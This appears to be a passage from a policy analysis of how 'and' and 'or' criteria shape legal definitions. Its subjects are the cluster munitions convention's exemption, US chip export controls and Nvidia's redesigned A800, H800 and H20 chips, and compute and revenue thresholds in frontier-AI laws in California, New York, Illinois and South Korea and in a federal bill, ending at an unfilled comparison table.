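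A permitted purpose can also be vague. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an incapacitating gas into a Moscow theatre where militants held some 800 hostages, and more than 120 hostages died, most of them from the gas. Russia could call this law enforcement, a permitted purpose. The treaty's members did not decide until 2021 that spraying chemicals that act on the central nervous system does not fit that purpose.

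### Five conditions for one exemption

A cluster munition is a shell, rocket or bomb that opens in the air and scatters smaller explosives. It endangers civilians over a wide area when it lands, and again later, when people come across submunitions that did not explode. The convention that the Diplomatic Conference for the Adoption of a Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008) adopted in Dublin prohibits any conventional munition designed to release explosive submunitions of less than 20 kilograms each. It has a few exclusions, for example for flares and for munitions with an exclusively air-defence role. The most important one is for a munition with "all of the following characteristics":

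1. It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
2. Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
3. Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object.
4. Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
5. Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature, such as a battery that runs out and leaves the submunition inoperable.

Joining the characteristics in this list with "and" makes the ban broad, because the list describes exempt weapons, and a weapon that lacks any one characteristic remains banned. The Cluster Munition Coalition's *What is a cluster bomb?* gives the example of a munition that has fewer than ten submunitions but is still banned because they do not each seek out a single target. China's five characteristics of unacceptable autonomous weapons are also joined by "and", but they would make a ban narrow because they describe the weapons to be banned.

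Three days before the delegates debated this text, the United Kingdom (2008) proposed an exemption joined by "or". It would have applied to submunitions that an operator fires directly into a defined area, that find and engage a point target, or that have a self-destruct system. These features address different dangers. Aiming protects people near the target during an attack, while a self-destruct system deals with duds. An exemption that requires only one of these features can therefore exempt a weapon that still poses the other danger.

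Self-destruct systems were also a poor proxy. The Israeli M85 was then the standard example of a submunition with such a system, and it failed 1% to 2.3% of the time in manufacturers' tests. Østern reports in *M85 study revisited* that about 10% failed in Lebanon, where Israel fired it in 2006. At one site, three shells had released 147 bomblets, and deminers found 17 unexploded. The manufacturers tested on hard, level ground, where the impact fuse nearly always works, so the self-destruct system was rarely needed. In Norwegian tests in 2006, that system caused only 26 of more than 9,300 detonations.

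An expert group under the CCW later considered a rival protocol that would also have bound military powers outside the 2008 convention (CCW GGE, 2011). The draft copied the convention's five conditions for exemption but added alternatives that were easier to meet. A FICHL policy brief describes the argument for negotiating it as being that something is better than nothing. The CCW's members did not adopt the protocol.

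| Text | Relevant route to exemption | Would a shell with M85s qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| British proposal, 2008 | Direct fire, *or* a point target, *or* a self-destruct system | Yes |
| Convention, 2008 | All five conditions | No |
| 2011 draft, from the whole protocol | All five conditions, *or* no more than 1% duds | Only if officials trusted the best test results |
| 2011 draft, from certain prohibitions | At least one safeguard, such as self-destruction | Arguably |

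A strict exemption keeps a rule's coverage broad only if the rule has no easier one. American policy has the same weakness as the 2011 draft. Cluster Munition Monitor's *United States* explains that a 2017 directive lets the Pentagon buy cluster munitions that meet at least one of three criteria, one of which is a dud rate of 1% or less.

### Why redesign is harder

The conditions also reinforce one another. A standard 155 mm artillery shell weighs about 45 kilograms, so nine submunitions of more than four kilograms each would leave little weight for the casing. The Swedish-made BONUS shell, which the Convention permits, carries two submunitions, each with a sensor to find its target. The Red Cross backed the weight condition at the Dublin conference because it would stop states from making up for the limit on numbers in other ways, according to the *Summary Record of Eleventh Session of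 the Committee of the Whole* (2008).

A weapon that meets only one of the conditions does not qualify for the exclusion. The US Army's new XM1208 shell releases nine bomblets, just inside the limit, but they are designed to clear an area, not to each find and hit a single target. The Intercept (2026) reports that the Israeli company Elbit had cancelled the original version, the M999, after a backlash from investors in countries that had signed the Convention. A state-owned Israeli company revived it, and neither Israel nor the United States is a member of the Convention. *Unacceptable Harm* (Borrie, 2009) records that France withdrew its F.1 shell, whose 63 submunitions had self-destruct systems but weighed only 244 grams each.

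An inspector can check most of the conditions from a weapon's design, by counting and weighing the submunitions and looking for a battery. Checking a limit on dud rates would depend on test results, which proved badly wrong in Lebanon.

Delegates in Dublin criticised the list on several grounds. Spain called the number of submunitions arbitrary and thought the text favoured one technology, and Finland warned that limits on number and weight ignored future developments. Venezuela saw no evidence that meeting every condition would prevent a munition from being indiscriminate. Venezuela's criticism is the hardest to answer, because the five conditions are proxies and nobody had shown what harm the exempt weapons would do in combat. Several states wanted no exemption at all for this reason. Canada replied that states should monitor new weapons and could amend the treaty by a two-thirds majority.

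Finland's warning has since become an argument for leaving the Convention. Lithuania withdrew in 2025, saying that more precise munitions with better self-destruct features had reduced the risk to civilians. Østern, of Norwegian People's Aid, which clears unexploded weapons, replies that no such munitions exist. According to the same analysis, even a true 1% failure rate would have left about 40,000 duds in southern Lebanon in 2006. The Convention still had 124 members in September 2026, when Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026) reported that civilian casualties were rising. Russia and Ukraine, which have both used cluster munitions in their war, never joined.

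## Chip export controls

Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, has redesigned chips to suit a legal definition, as gunmakers and carmakers did with their products. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of chips that met two criteria joined by "and". Nvidia sold China a version that met only one, and a year later the government rewrote the definition.

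The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, runs the controls. A company needs a licence to export a covered chip to China. From 2022 the bureau reviewed most applications under a "presumption of denial", so companies usually could not export covered chips there.

### How the rules measure a chip

The 2022 definition used two measurements. One is the chip's speed at arithmetic, weighted by the length of the numbers it handles, because an operation on 16-bit numbers does more work than one on 8-bit numbers. Later rules call this total processing performance, or TPP:

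TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, can perform 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying 312 by the bit length gives 312 × 16 = 4,992. The chip is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so the result is the same. When a chip's results differ, the highest one counts.

The other measurement is interconnect bandwidth, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, in gigabytes per second (GB/s). Developers train large models on thousands of chips at once, and the chips must keep exchanging intermediate results. A100s do this at 600 GB/s over Nvidia's NVLink.

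The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) covered chips with a transfer rate of 600 GB/s or more "and any of the following", then listed four ways to reach a performance of 4,800. The four differ in the type of circuit that does the arithmetic: conventional processors, other digital units, analogue units, or any combination whose scores add up to 4,800. A designer therefore could not avoid the performance criterion by switching to another type of circuit. But every covered chip also had to meet the transfer-rate criterion, so a chip below 600 GB/s was outside the definition however fast it was at arithmetic.

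The bureau did block one easy way to avoid meeting the transfer criterion. The definition included chips that "have or are programmable to have" the listed rate, so Nvidia could not exclude a chip by slowing its link with software that a buyer could change back.

The transfer criterion also kept most gaming hardware out. Graphics cards for games can be very fast at arithmetic, but the connections between them are slow. If the bureau had joined its criteria with "or", the rule would have covered the fastest of these cards. Read literally, it would also have covered the chips in network switches, which move large amounts of data but do little arithmetic.

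### The A800 and H800

Nvidia had advance notice of the definition. In August 2022 the government told Nvidia by letter that it needed licences to sell China the A100, its successor the H100, and any future chip that roughly matched the A100 in *both* performance and chip-to-chip speed. Nvidia put the A800 into production that quarter and announced it in November. The H800 followed in March 2023.

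The A800 has the same arithmetic performance as the A100, but its NVLink runs at 400 GB/s instead of 600. Its connection to the host computer adds 64 GB/s, for a total of 464, well below the limit. The H800 matches the H100 at the arithmetic used in AI, with a TPP of about 15,800. Nvidia cut the H800's NVLink from 900 GB/s to 400 and slowed the 64-bit arithmetic that scientists use in simulations.

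Under this definition, China therefore needed a licence to buy the A100 but not the newer H800, which has more than three times the A100's processing performance.

A slower link delays training more when chips spend more of their time waiting for data. Suppose an H100 cluster spends 10% of a training run waiting for NVLink. With H800s, that part takes 900/400 = 2.25 times as long, so the whole run takes 12.5% longer. Moving from A100s to A800s under the same assumption adds 5%. Press estimates in 2023 were similar, at 10% to 30% more time for some tasks on the H800. Engineers can recover part of the lost time by having chips calculate while they wait. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this when it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in 2024, setting aside 20 of each chip's 132 processor blocks to manage communication.

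Nvidia published no unit sales for either chip. In August 2023, the press reported that Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent had ordered about 100,000 A800s, worth $1 billion, for delivery that year, and another $4 billion of Nvidia processors for delivery in 2024.

### The October 2023 rewrite

In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security explains that it had learned of additional chips with "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. The bureau dropped the transfer rate from the definition. Nvidia had designed its chips for China around that parameter, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

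Performance alone would have left another way around the rule. If 4,800 had been the only limit, a designer could have cut an A100 in half and sold the halves, each with a TPP of 2,496. To prevent this, the bureau added performance density:

performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres

The area includes only logic circuits made with three-dimensional transistors, not separate memory. The A100 has an area of 826 mm², so its density is 4,992 ÷ 826 ≈ 6.0. If the chip were split into two equal halves, each would have half the performance and half the area, and therefore the same density.

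The new definition has two tiers. A chip needs a full licence if it has

- a TPP of 4,800 or more; *or*
- a TPP of 1,600 or more *and* a density of 5.92 or more.

The lower tier covers a chip that has

- a TPP of at least 2,400 but below 4,800 *and* a density of at least 1.6 but below 5.92; *or*
- a TPP of 1,600 or more *and* a density of at least 3.2 but below 5.92.

Exporters had to notify the Bureau of Industry and Security at least 25 days before exporting a lower-tier chip to China, and officials could then refuse the sale. The bureau summarised the upper tier as covering chips that exceed "either of two parameters", but this omits the 1,600 minimum that chips must also meet to be covered for their density. Without that minimum, a small, efficient chip could be covered for its density alone.

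For a chip meant for data centres, the four routes combine as follows.

| TPP | Full licence | Advance notice | Outside the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1,600 | Never | Never | Always |
| 1,600 to below 2,400 | Density of 5.92 or more | Density from 3.2 to below 5.92 | Density below 3.2 |
| 2,400 to below 4,800 | Density of 5.92 or more | Density from 1.6 to below 5.92 | Density below 1.6 |
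| 4,800 or more | Always | Never | Never |

Three of the four routes use "and", but they are still not easy to avoid. To keep a TPP of 4,000 and stay outside the definition, a designer would need more than 4,000 ÷ 1.6 = 2,500 mm² of silicon, about three times the area of the largest chip that standard equipment can print. Mounting several weak chips on one circuit board would not help either, because the limits apply to the board as a whole, as CSET explains.

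The practical way to avoid the controls is to reduce a chip's performance. This also lowers its density, which is performance divided by area, so one change can take the chip out of all four routes to coverage. But it removes the computing power that the bureau wanted to keep from China.

The next table applies both definitions to Nvidia's chips, using its published specifications.

| Chip | TPP | NVLink (GB/s) | Density | October 2022 | October 2023 |
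|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Covered | Full licence |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | Outside | Full licence |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | 19.4 | Covered | Full licence |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 19.4 | Outside | Full licence |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | Outside | Outside |

### The H20

Nvidia designed the H20 for the new definition. It uses the same 814 mm² piece of silicon as the H100, with most of the arithmetic units disabled. Its TPP of 2,368 is just below the lower tier's limit of 2,400, and its density of 2.9 is just below the limit of 3.2. Since the transfer rate no longer mattered, Nvidia restored the link to 900 GB/s.

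The H20 has only about 15% of the H100's arithmetic performance, so it is poor for training large models, but it is much better at running them. A language model has to read its parameters from memory to generate each word, so memory speed often limits how fast it runs. The H20's memory delivers 4,000 GB/s, compared with 3,350 for the standard H100, so it could be up to 19% faster on work limited by memory. None of the routes in the 2023 definition measured memory speed. In December 2024 the bureau restricted sales to China of advanced memory chips by themselves, but not of processors such as the H20 that already contain them.

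In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. The letter also covered any other chip that achieved the H20's "memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". Either fast memory or a fast interconnect could therefore be enough to make a chip subject to the requirement, whereas a slow interconnect had been enough to exempt a chip in 2022. Because the letter named the H20, Nvidia could not avoid the requirement by disputing that chip's measurements.

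Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter before the requirement took effect. It could not ship another $2.5 billion, and it wrote off $4.5 billion in inventory and purchase commitments.

The Trump administration then reversed the policy. In July 2025 it said it would grant licences for the H20, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15% of the revenue. By then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the chip, and sales in the quarter to October were only about $50 million. On 8 December, according to JD Supra, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200 in exchange for a 25% fee. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, and has nearly seven times the processing performance of the H20.

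### The 2026 rule on H200-class chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) carried out that decision on 15 January. Companies still need a licence, but officials now review applications case by case, without presuming denial, if the chip has both a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Eligible for case-by-case review? |
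|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | about 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes, if the exporter meets the other conditions |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes, on the same terms |
| An invented chip | 18,000 | 7,000 | No |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

A chip must meet every criterion on this list to get lenient treatment, so the "and" keeps the restriction broad, as in the cluster munitions treaty. The presumption of denial still applies to any chip that reaches 21,000 *or* 6,500 GB/s.

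A designer could still aim for just below both limits, so the rule adds three requirements. Exports of a chip to China may not exceed 50% of the shipments of the same chip to customers in the United States, measured by total processing performance. If Nvidia made a new A800 only for China, it could not export any there, because it would have no American shipments. The 2022 definition had no comparable cap. The exporter must also explain any change to the chip's specifications since its launch, and an independent American laboratory must test a sample before each shipment to confirm the figures.

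An applicant must also satisfy all of the further conditions on supply to American customers, military users, physical security and remote access. Some are harder to check than a chip's speed, such as the requirement that the exporter certify that the sales will not divert factory capacity that would otherwise serve Americans. The case-by-case policy applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. Officials still presume denial for shipments from other countries and for sales to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

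ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* quotes BIS head Jeffrey Kessler as arguing that controls should evolve with technology and that these sales would strengthen American industry. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, counters that even half of American sales would dramatically improve China's capabilities. It calls the guidelines tough but their enforcement weak. How strict case-by-case review is also depends on the officials who carry it out. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Kessler pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people with knowledge of the matter.

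### The position in late 2026

In July, Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, described deliveries as negligible even though more buyers had licences. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that the first H200s for ByteDance and Tencent arrived in August. By then China was also approving imports case by case. The US reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside mainland China.

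Sales rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October. But on 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China and had no current plans to resume, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Kress gave no reason. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) notes that Nvidia also left Chinese data-centre revenue out of its forecast.

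Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) mentions new American export rules issued on 16 November, the day before Kress spoke, so the January limits may no longer be the whole test for sales to China.

### Gaming cards and lost sales

When the bureau dropped the transfer rate in 2023, it made the definition harder to avoid but also removed the criterion that had kept gaming cards out. It tried to replace that criterion with an exclusion for any chip whose maker neither designs nor markets it for data centres *and* whose TPP is below 4,800. CSET, which checked more than 100 chips, explains that a TPP limit of 1,600 alone would have covered consumer gaming chips and discontinued data-centre chips that the government did not want to control.

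The exclusion did not cover the fastest gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 4090. It has a TPP of about 5,300 and no NVLink, so the 2022 definition left it out and the 2023 definition included it. Exporters to China had to use the notification procedure. Within months Nvidia was selling the RTX 4090 D in China, with 11% fewer processing cores and a TPP of about 4,700. The new card qualified for the exclusion because it was a gaming card with a TPP below 4,800. The wider definition had covered a product made for games, yet Nvidia could still avoid the controls by giving up some computing power.

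A second objection is that the controls cost American companies sales and help their Chinese rivals. Companies raised this even about the narrower 2022 definition. In comments that the Bureau of Industry and Security published with the 2023 rule, a member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would fill the gap. Another commenter said the controls had already given China's materials suppliers a significant boost. The bureau accepted that Chinese firms might try to fill gaps in the market, but said it had targeted key items that China did not make for itself.

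Nvidia lost money on the H20, as its write-off shows, and James reports that Chinese-made chips had cornered the market by the time the H200 arrived. It is less clear how much of this was due to the definition's wording. China's government discouraged purchases of the H20 even after Washington allowed them, and it limited imports of the H200. A narrower American definition would not have removed those obstacles. China also had its own reasons to support domestic chipmakers, although the American controls made them more urgent.

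### Whether the A800 was a loophole

Some defenders of Nvidia argue that it did not exploit a mistake, because a threshold defines what companies may sell as well as what they may not. Nvidia said the A800 met the government's "clear test" and could not be programmed to exceed the limit. CSET also says Nvidia developed such chips legally. The bureau had said it wanted focused controls that did not unduly interfere with commercial trade. In December 2023, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said Nvidia could and should sell AI chips to China, but not the most powerful ones.

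Raimondo had also warned that month that if a company redesigned a chip around a particular cut-off in a way that enabled China to do AI, she would put it under export controls the next day. The two statements are consistent if the government meant to allow weaker chips but not chips that were weaker only on paper. On that reading, each redesign can be judged by the performance it gave up.

| Redesign | Criterion it failed | AI computing power given up | Link speed given up |
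|---|---|---|---|
| A100 to A800 | Transfer rate | None | 33% |
| H100 to H800 | Transfer rate | None | 56% |
| RTX 4090 to RTX 4090 D | TPP of 4,800 | 11% | None |
| H100 to H20 | All four performance and density routes | 85% | None |

By this standard, it is hard to argue that the H800 was an intended product, because it let Chinese developers train models nearly as well as the chip it replaced. The case is easier to argue for the H20, because the 2023 definition made Nvidia remove most of the chip's value for training, which the bureau had named as its main concern. If officials also wanted to limit how fast China could *run* models, the definition lacked a criterion for memory speed, and changing "and" to "or" among the existing criteria would not have added one.

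## Compute thresholds and company-size tests in US and Korean law

Laws in California, New York, Illinois and South Korea apply to developers who have trained a very large model. All four use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but they combine it with different criteria. Early texts in California and New York also included an alternative criterion for models that matched a large one without an equally large training run, but legislators removed it from both.

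### California's SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It would have required developers of "covered models" to write a safety protocol, keep the ability to shut a model down and, in the final text, hire an outside auditor every year. At first, the definition of a covered model joined its criteria with "or", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)*. Under the version that the Senate passed in May, a model was covered if it took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, *or* if it could reasonably be expected to perform as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with that many operations in 2024. The bill included the performance test because better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations.

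By June the Assembly was working on a different text, which covered a model only if training it took more than 10²⁶ operations *and* cost more than $100 million. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* observes that the May draft guarded against covering too few models in future, while the final text guarded against covering too many.

Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data, remained the one alternative route to coverage. A developer who fine-tuned a covered model created a new covered model if the extra training took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Below that figure, the original developer stayed responsible. In *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection doubted that this was workable. GPT-4 was trained on 13 trillion tokens, according to leaked and possibly unreliable figures. OpenAI said that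 a model's behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is one token for every 65 million in the original training.

The final text, which AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) reproduces, added a $10 million cost test to both the fine-tuning route and the list of "derivatives" that the original developer had to guard against. On a literal reading, a copy that someone had retrained for $10,000 was not a derivative unless they had also combined it with other software.

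The Assembly committee found easier ways to avoid the duties in the draft it received. The draft exempted derivative models from most duties and counted an unmodified copy as a derivative, so a developer could train a model, copy it to other hardware and claim the exemption for the copy. The definition of "developer" excluded computing clusters, and the committee wondered whether OpenAI would stop being a developer if it bought a cluster and trained only its own model there. Developers could also exempt themselves by certifying, before training, that a model would have no hazardous capability. The committee removed all three exclusions.

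### When the cost floor starts to matter

The $100 million floor was redundant at first. To see when it would have started to exclude models, take Nvidia's H100 chip, which performs at most about 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. If a training run keeps the chips 40% busy, the run needs

10²⁶ ÷ (9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 3,600) ≈ 70 million chip-hours

At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, that comes to $140 million. The floor begins to exclude models above 10²⁶ operations if the rent falls below about $1.42. The bill valued computing at the average market price of cloud computing at the start of training, so a developer with cheap chips of its own could not use its lower costs instead.

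Suppose the price of computing falls by 30% a year, the floor, which the bill indexed to inflation, rises by 3% a year, and the number of operations needed to reach a given level of performance halves each year. The last two columns give the smallest training run that each version of the bill would cover.

| Years passed | Cost of 10²⁶ operations | Floor | Final text covers runs above | May draft covers runs from about |
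|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $140 million | $100 million | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 1.0 × 10²⁶ |
| 1 | $98 million | $103 million | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 5.0 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | $69 million | $106 million | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | $48 million | $109 million | 2.3 × 10²⁶ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 4 | $34 million | $113 million | 3.3 × 10²⁶ | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 5 | $24 million | $116 million | 4.9 × 10²⁶ | 3.1 × 10²⁴ |

The two versions start with the same threshold, but after five years their thresholds differ by a factor of almost 160. The rates are invented, but any fall in prices and any gain in efficiency would make the thresholds diverge.

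From 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute threshold but not the $100 million floor. In the table's first year, lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ would have added only runs above 7.1 × 10²⁵, the amount of compute that $100 million buys. From the next year on, lowering it would have had no effect. The Assembly committee anticipated this and wrote that the legislature might have to amend the floor if cheap 10²⁶ models proved dangerous.

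Whether the rising threshold is a defect depends on what makes a model dangerous. The final text fits the view that a model is dangerous when its abilities are ahead of everyone else's defences. On that view, a model whose abilities were new five years earlier may need little oversight, and the committee thought it might make no sense to test models trained with 10²⁶ operations rigorously once models a thousand times larger existed. The May draft fits the view that the danger is a fixed skill, such as helping someone make a pathogen, which is no less dangerous when models that have it become cheaper to train.

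### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 (*SB 1047 Veto Message*). He thought the bill covered too little, because smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the expensive ones or more so, and a law that left them out could give the public "a false sense of security". He also thought it covered too much, because it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not anyone used the system in a high-risk setting.

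Meeting these objections requires opposite changes. Covering small, specialised models requires another route joined by "or". The May draft's performance route would not have covered them, since it relied on benchmarks of *general* performance. Exempting harmless uses requires another criterion joined by "and", but a criterion about use could not have governed the duties that begin before training.

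### Distilled models in New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature did include a way to cover one kind of small model, those trained by distillation. A language model usually learns by predicting the next word of a text and being corrected against the word that follows. In distillation, a larger model (the teacher) gives a smaller one (the student) richer material to imitate, such as a probability for every possible next word or thousands of worked answers.

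An experiment by DeepSeek in early 2025 illustrates the savings in computation. The company fine-tuned a model with 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its much larger R1 model. The fine-tuned model solved 72.6% of the problems from a mathematics competition, compared with 47% when DeepSeek trained the same starting model by large-scale trial and error, without R1's examples. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, one training pass through them took 6 × 3.2 × 10¹⁰ × 4 × 10⁹ ≈ 7.7 × 10²⁰ operations, less than a hundred-thousandth of 10²⁶.

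The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, defined a frontier model as either

- a model that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of computing to train; *or*
- a model that someone produced by distilling a model of that kind, if the computing for the new model cost more than $5 million.

The distillation route was narrower than it looks, because only a "large developer" had duties. A large developer had to have trained a frontier model *and* spent more than $100 million on computing to train such models. A start-up that distilled another company's model for $7 million would have made a frontier model without becoming a large developer. The route mainly covered companies that had already trained a giant model and then sold a smaller version of it.

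The wording was open to dispute even there. It covered only "supervised" techniques, so a developer might have avoided it by using the teacher model to grade the student model's attempts instead of supplying answers to copy. The student also had to have "similar or equivalent capabilities", and its developer could deny that it did.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 but wrote that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The legislature had agreed to amend it, and Hochul signed the new version on 27 March 2026. That version, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced the definitions with what Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* describes as a nearly verbatim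 copy of California's.

Some of the amendments broadened coverage and others narrowed it. Deleting the $100 million cost floor removed a criterion joined by "and", which made the definition broader, or would have as computing became cheaper. Deleting the distillation route removed an alternative joined by "or", which made the definition narrower. A new requirement that the model be general-purpose narrowed it further. The developer test changed from what a company spends on computing to what it earns, which affects different companies. The new version also lightened the duties by dropping a ban on deploying models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

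### The layers of SB 53 and SB 315

California's second attempt, SB 53, became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. Its definitions, which Counsel Stack reproduces, refer to one another. Written out in full, they cover a company as a "large frontier developer" only if every one of these statements is true:

1. It has an AI model, meaning a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs.
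2. The model's training data set is broad.
3. Its design aims at "generality of output".
4. People can adapt it to a wide range of distinctive tasks.
5. Training took more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification.
6. The company trained the model itself or has started to.
7. The company and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

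A model that meets the first four criteria is a "foundation model", and one that also meets the fifth is a "frontier model". A company that meets the first six is a "frontier developer", whose main duties are to publish a transparency report with each new frontier model and to report critical safety incidents. A frontier developer with revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

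Illinois uses the same layers in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Act on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. RAISE takes effect the same day. One large difference, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), is that Illinois requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, with audits beginning in 2028.

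All seven criteria are joined by "and", so failing any one is enough to avoid the heavier duties. The second, third and fourth matter most for Newsom's worry about specialised models. A company could use 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model that takes in only protein and DNA sequences and designs new ones, and the model would arguably not be a foundation model. SB 1047 had no foundation-model requirement. The fifth criterion is harder to avoid than it was in some earlier texts, because a developer must keep counting operations after the first stage of training ends.

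California's legislature knew that the definition might miss dangerous models. In its findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it acknowledges that models that are behind the frontier or come from smaller companies "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future, and that more legislation may then be necessary.

### Korea's three conditions

South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since 22 January 2026. It requires developers of certain powerful systems to identify and reduce risks throughout a system's life and to monitor safety incidents. The act left the compute threshold to a presidential decree, and the decree added two more conditions. A system is covered only if

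- its training took at least 10²⁶ operations in total;
- it uses the most advanced AI technology of its time; *and*
- its risks could have a broad and serious effect on people's lives, physical safety or basic rights.

When the act took effect, the science ministry said no existing model met all three conditions. Public estimates already put a few models above 10²⁶ operations, so the ministry presumably either doubted those estimates or thought the models failed another condition.

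The condition about the most advanced technology removes models from coverage as they age. SB 1047's cost floor would have had a similar effect, but it depended on the price of computing rather than on the state of the technology. The condition about risk requires a judgement that the other two do not, and a developer cannot make it with any confidence from the wording. If the developer and the ministry disagree, the model is not covered until the ministry prevails. The European Union instead presumes that a model above 10²⁵ operations is covered.

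The same decree uses "or" for a much lighter duty. A foreign company with no address in Korea has to appoint a local representative if it meets any of several size tests, including total revenue of 1 trillion won, AI revenue of 10 billion won, and a million daily users in Korea. A company with a popular chatbot could easily need a representative even if the safety rule covers none of its models.

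### The federal FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill numbered H.R. 9925, would set national rules. It starts with the states' definition of a frontier model, then sorts developers by two measures of size, both of which cover the previous 36 months and include affiliates.

| Tier | Revenue | | AI development spending | Main added duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
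| Frontier developer | Any | | Any | Transparency and incident reports |
| Large | Above $50 million | *and* | At least $1 billion | Risk framework and annual audit |
| Very large | Above $5 billion | *and* | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside body |

Because of the "and", a company leaves a tier if it drops below either figure. The bill counts money spent on developing, training, fine-tuning, modifying, securing and evaluating AI, but does not mention the cost of running models for customers. A company with $6 billion in revenue and $10.4 billion in AI spending would therefore leave the top tier if its accountants could attribute another $500 million of its data-centre costs to running models for customers. To drop below the revenue limit, it would have to give up a billion dollars of sales. The three-year window does make it harder to move spending between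 periods.

The bill would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending, but not lower them. It tells this official to set them so that they cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and no others, but raising a threshold can only remove developers. If a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations turned out to be dangerous, only Congress could bring its developer under the bill's rules. States could not easily fill the gap, because the bill would bar them from imposing their own rules on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as targets of that clause.

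The one-way power can be defended because it prevents an agency from extending its own reach to companies that Congress meant to spare, and because models above 10²⁶ operations will become more common every year. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed that figure so far but that analysts expect many more.

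The House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and it had not reached the floor by mid-September. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the AI bills that committees approved over the summer had reached the floor by then either.

### Four developers under eight laws and drafts

Four invented companies show how the definitions differ. Computing costs them the $140 million per 10²⁶ operations assumed earlier.

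- *Alder* trained a general-purpose model with 5 × 10²⁶ operations. It earned $9 billion last year and $24 billion over three years, and spent $15 billion on AI development in those three years.
- *Birch* trained a general-purpose model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. It has spent $4 billion of its investors' money in three years and earned $20 million.
- *Cedar* distilled Alder's model into a small one with 5 × 10²⁴ operations, for $7 million. Its app brought in $700 million last year.
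- *Rowan* used better algorithms to train a model with only 6 × 10²⁵ operations. It earned $2 billion last year.

The models of Cedar and Rowan perform as well as a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations did in 2024.

| Law or draft | Alder | Birch | Cedar | Rowan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
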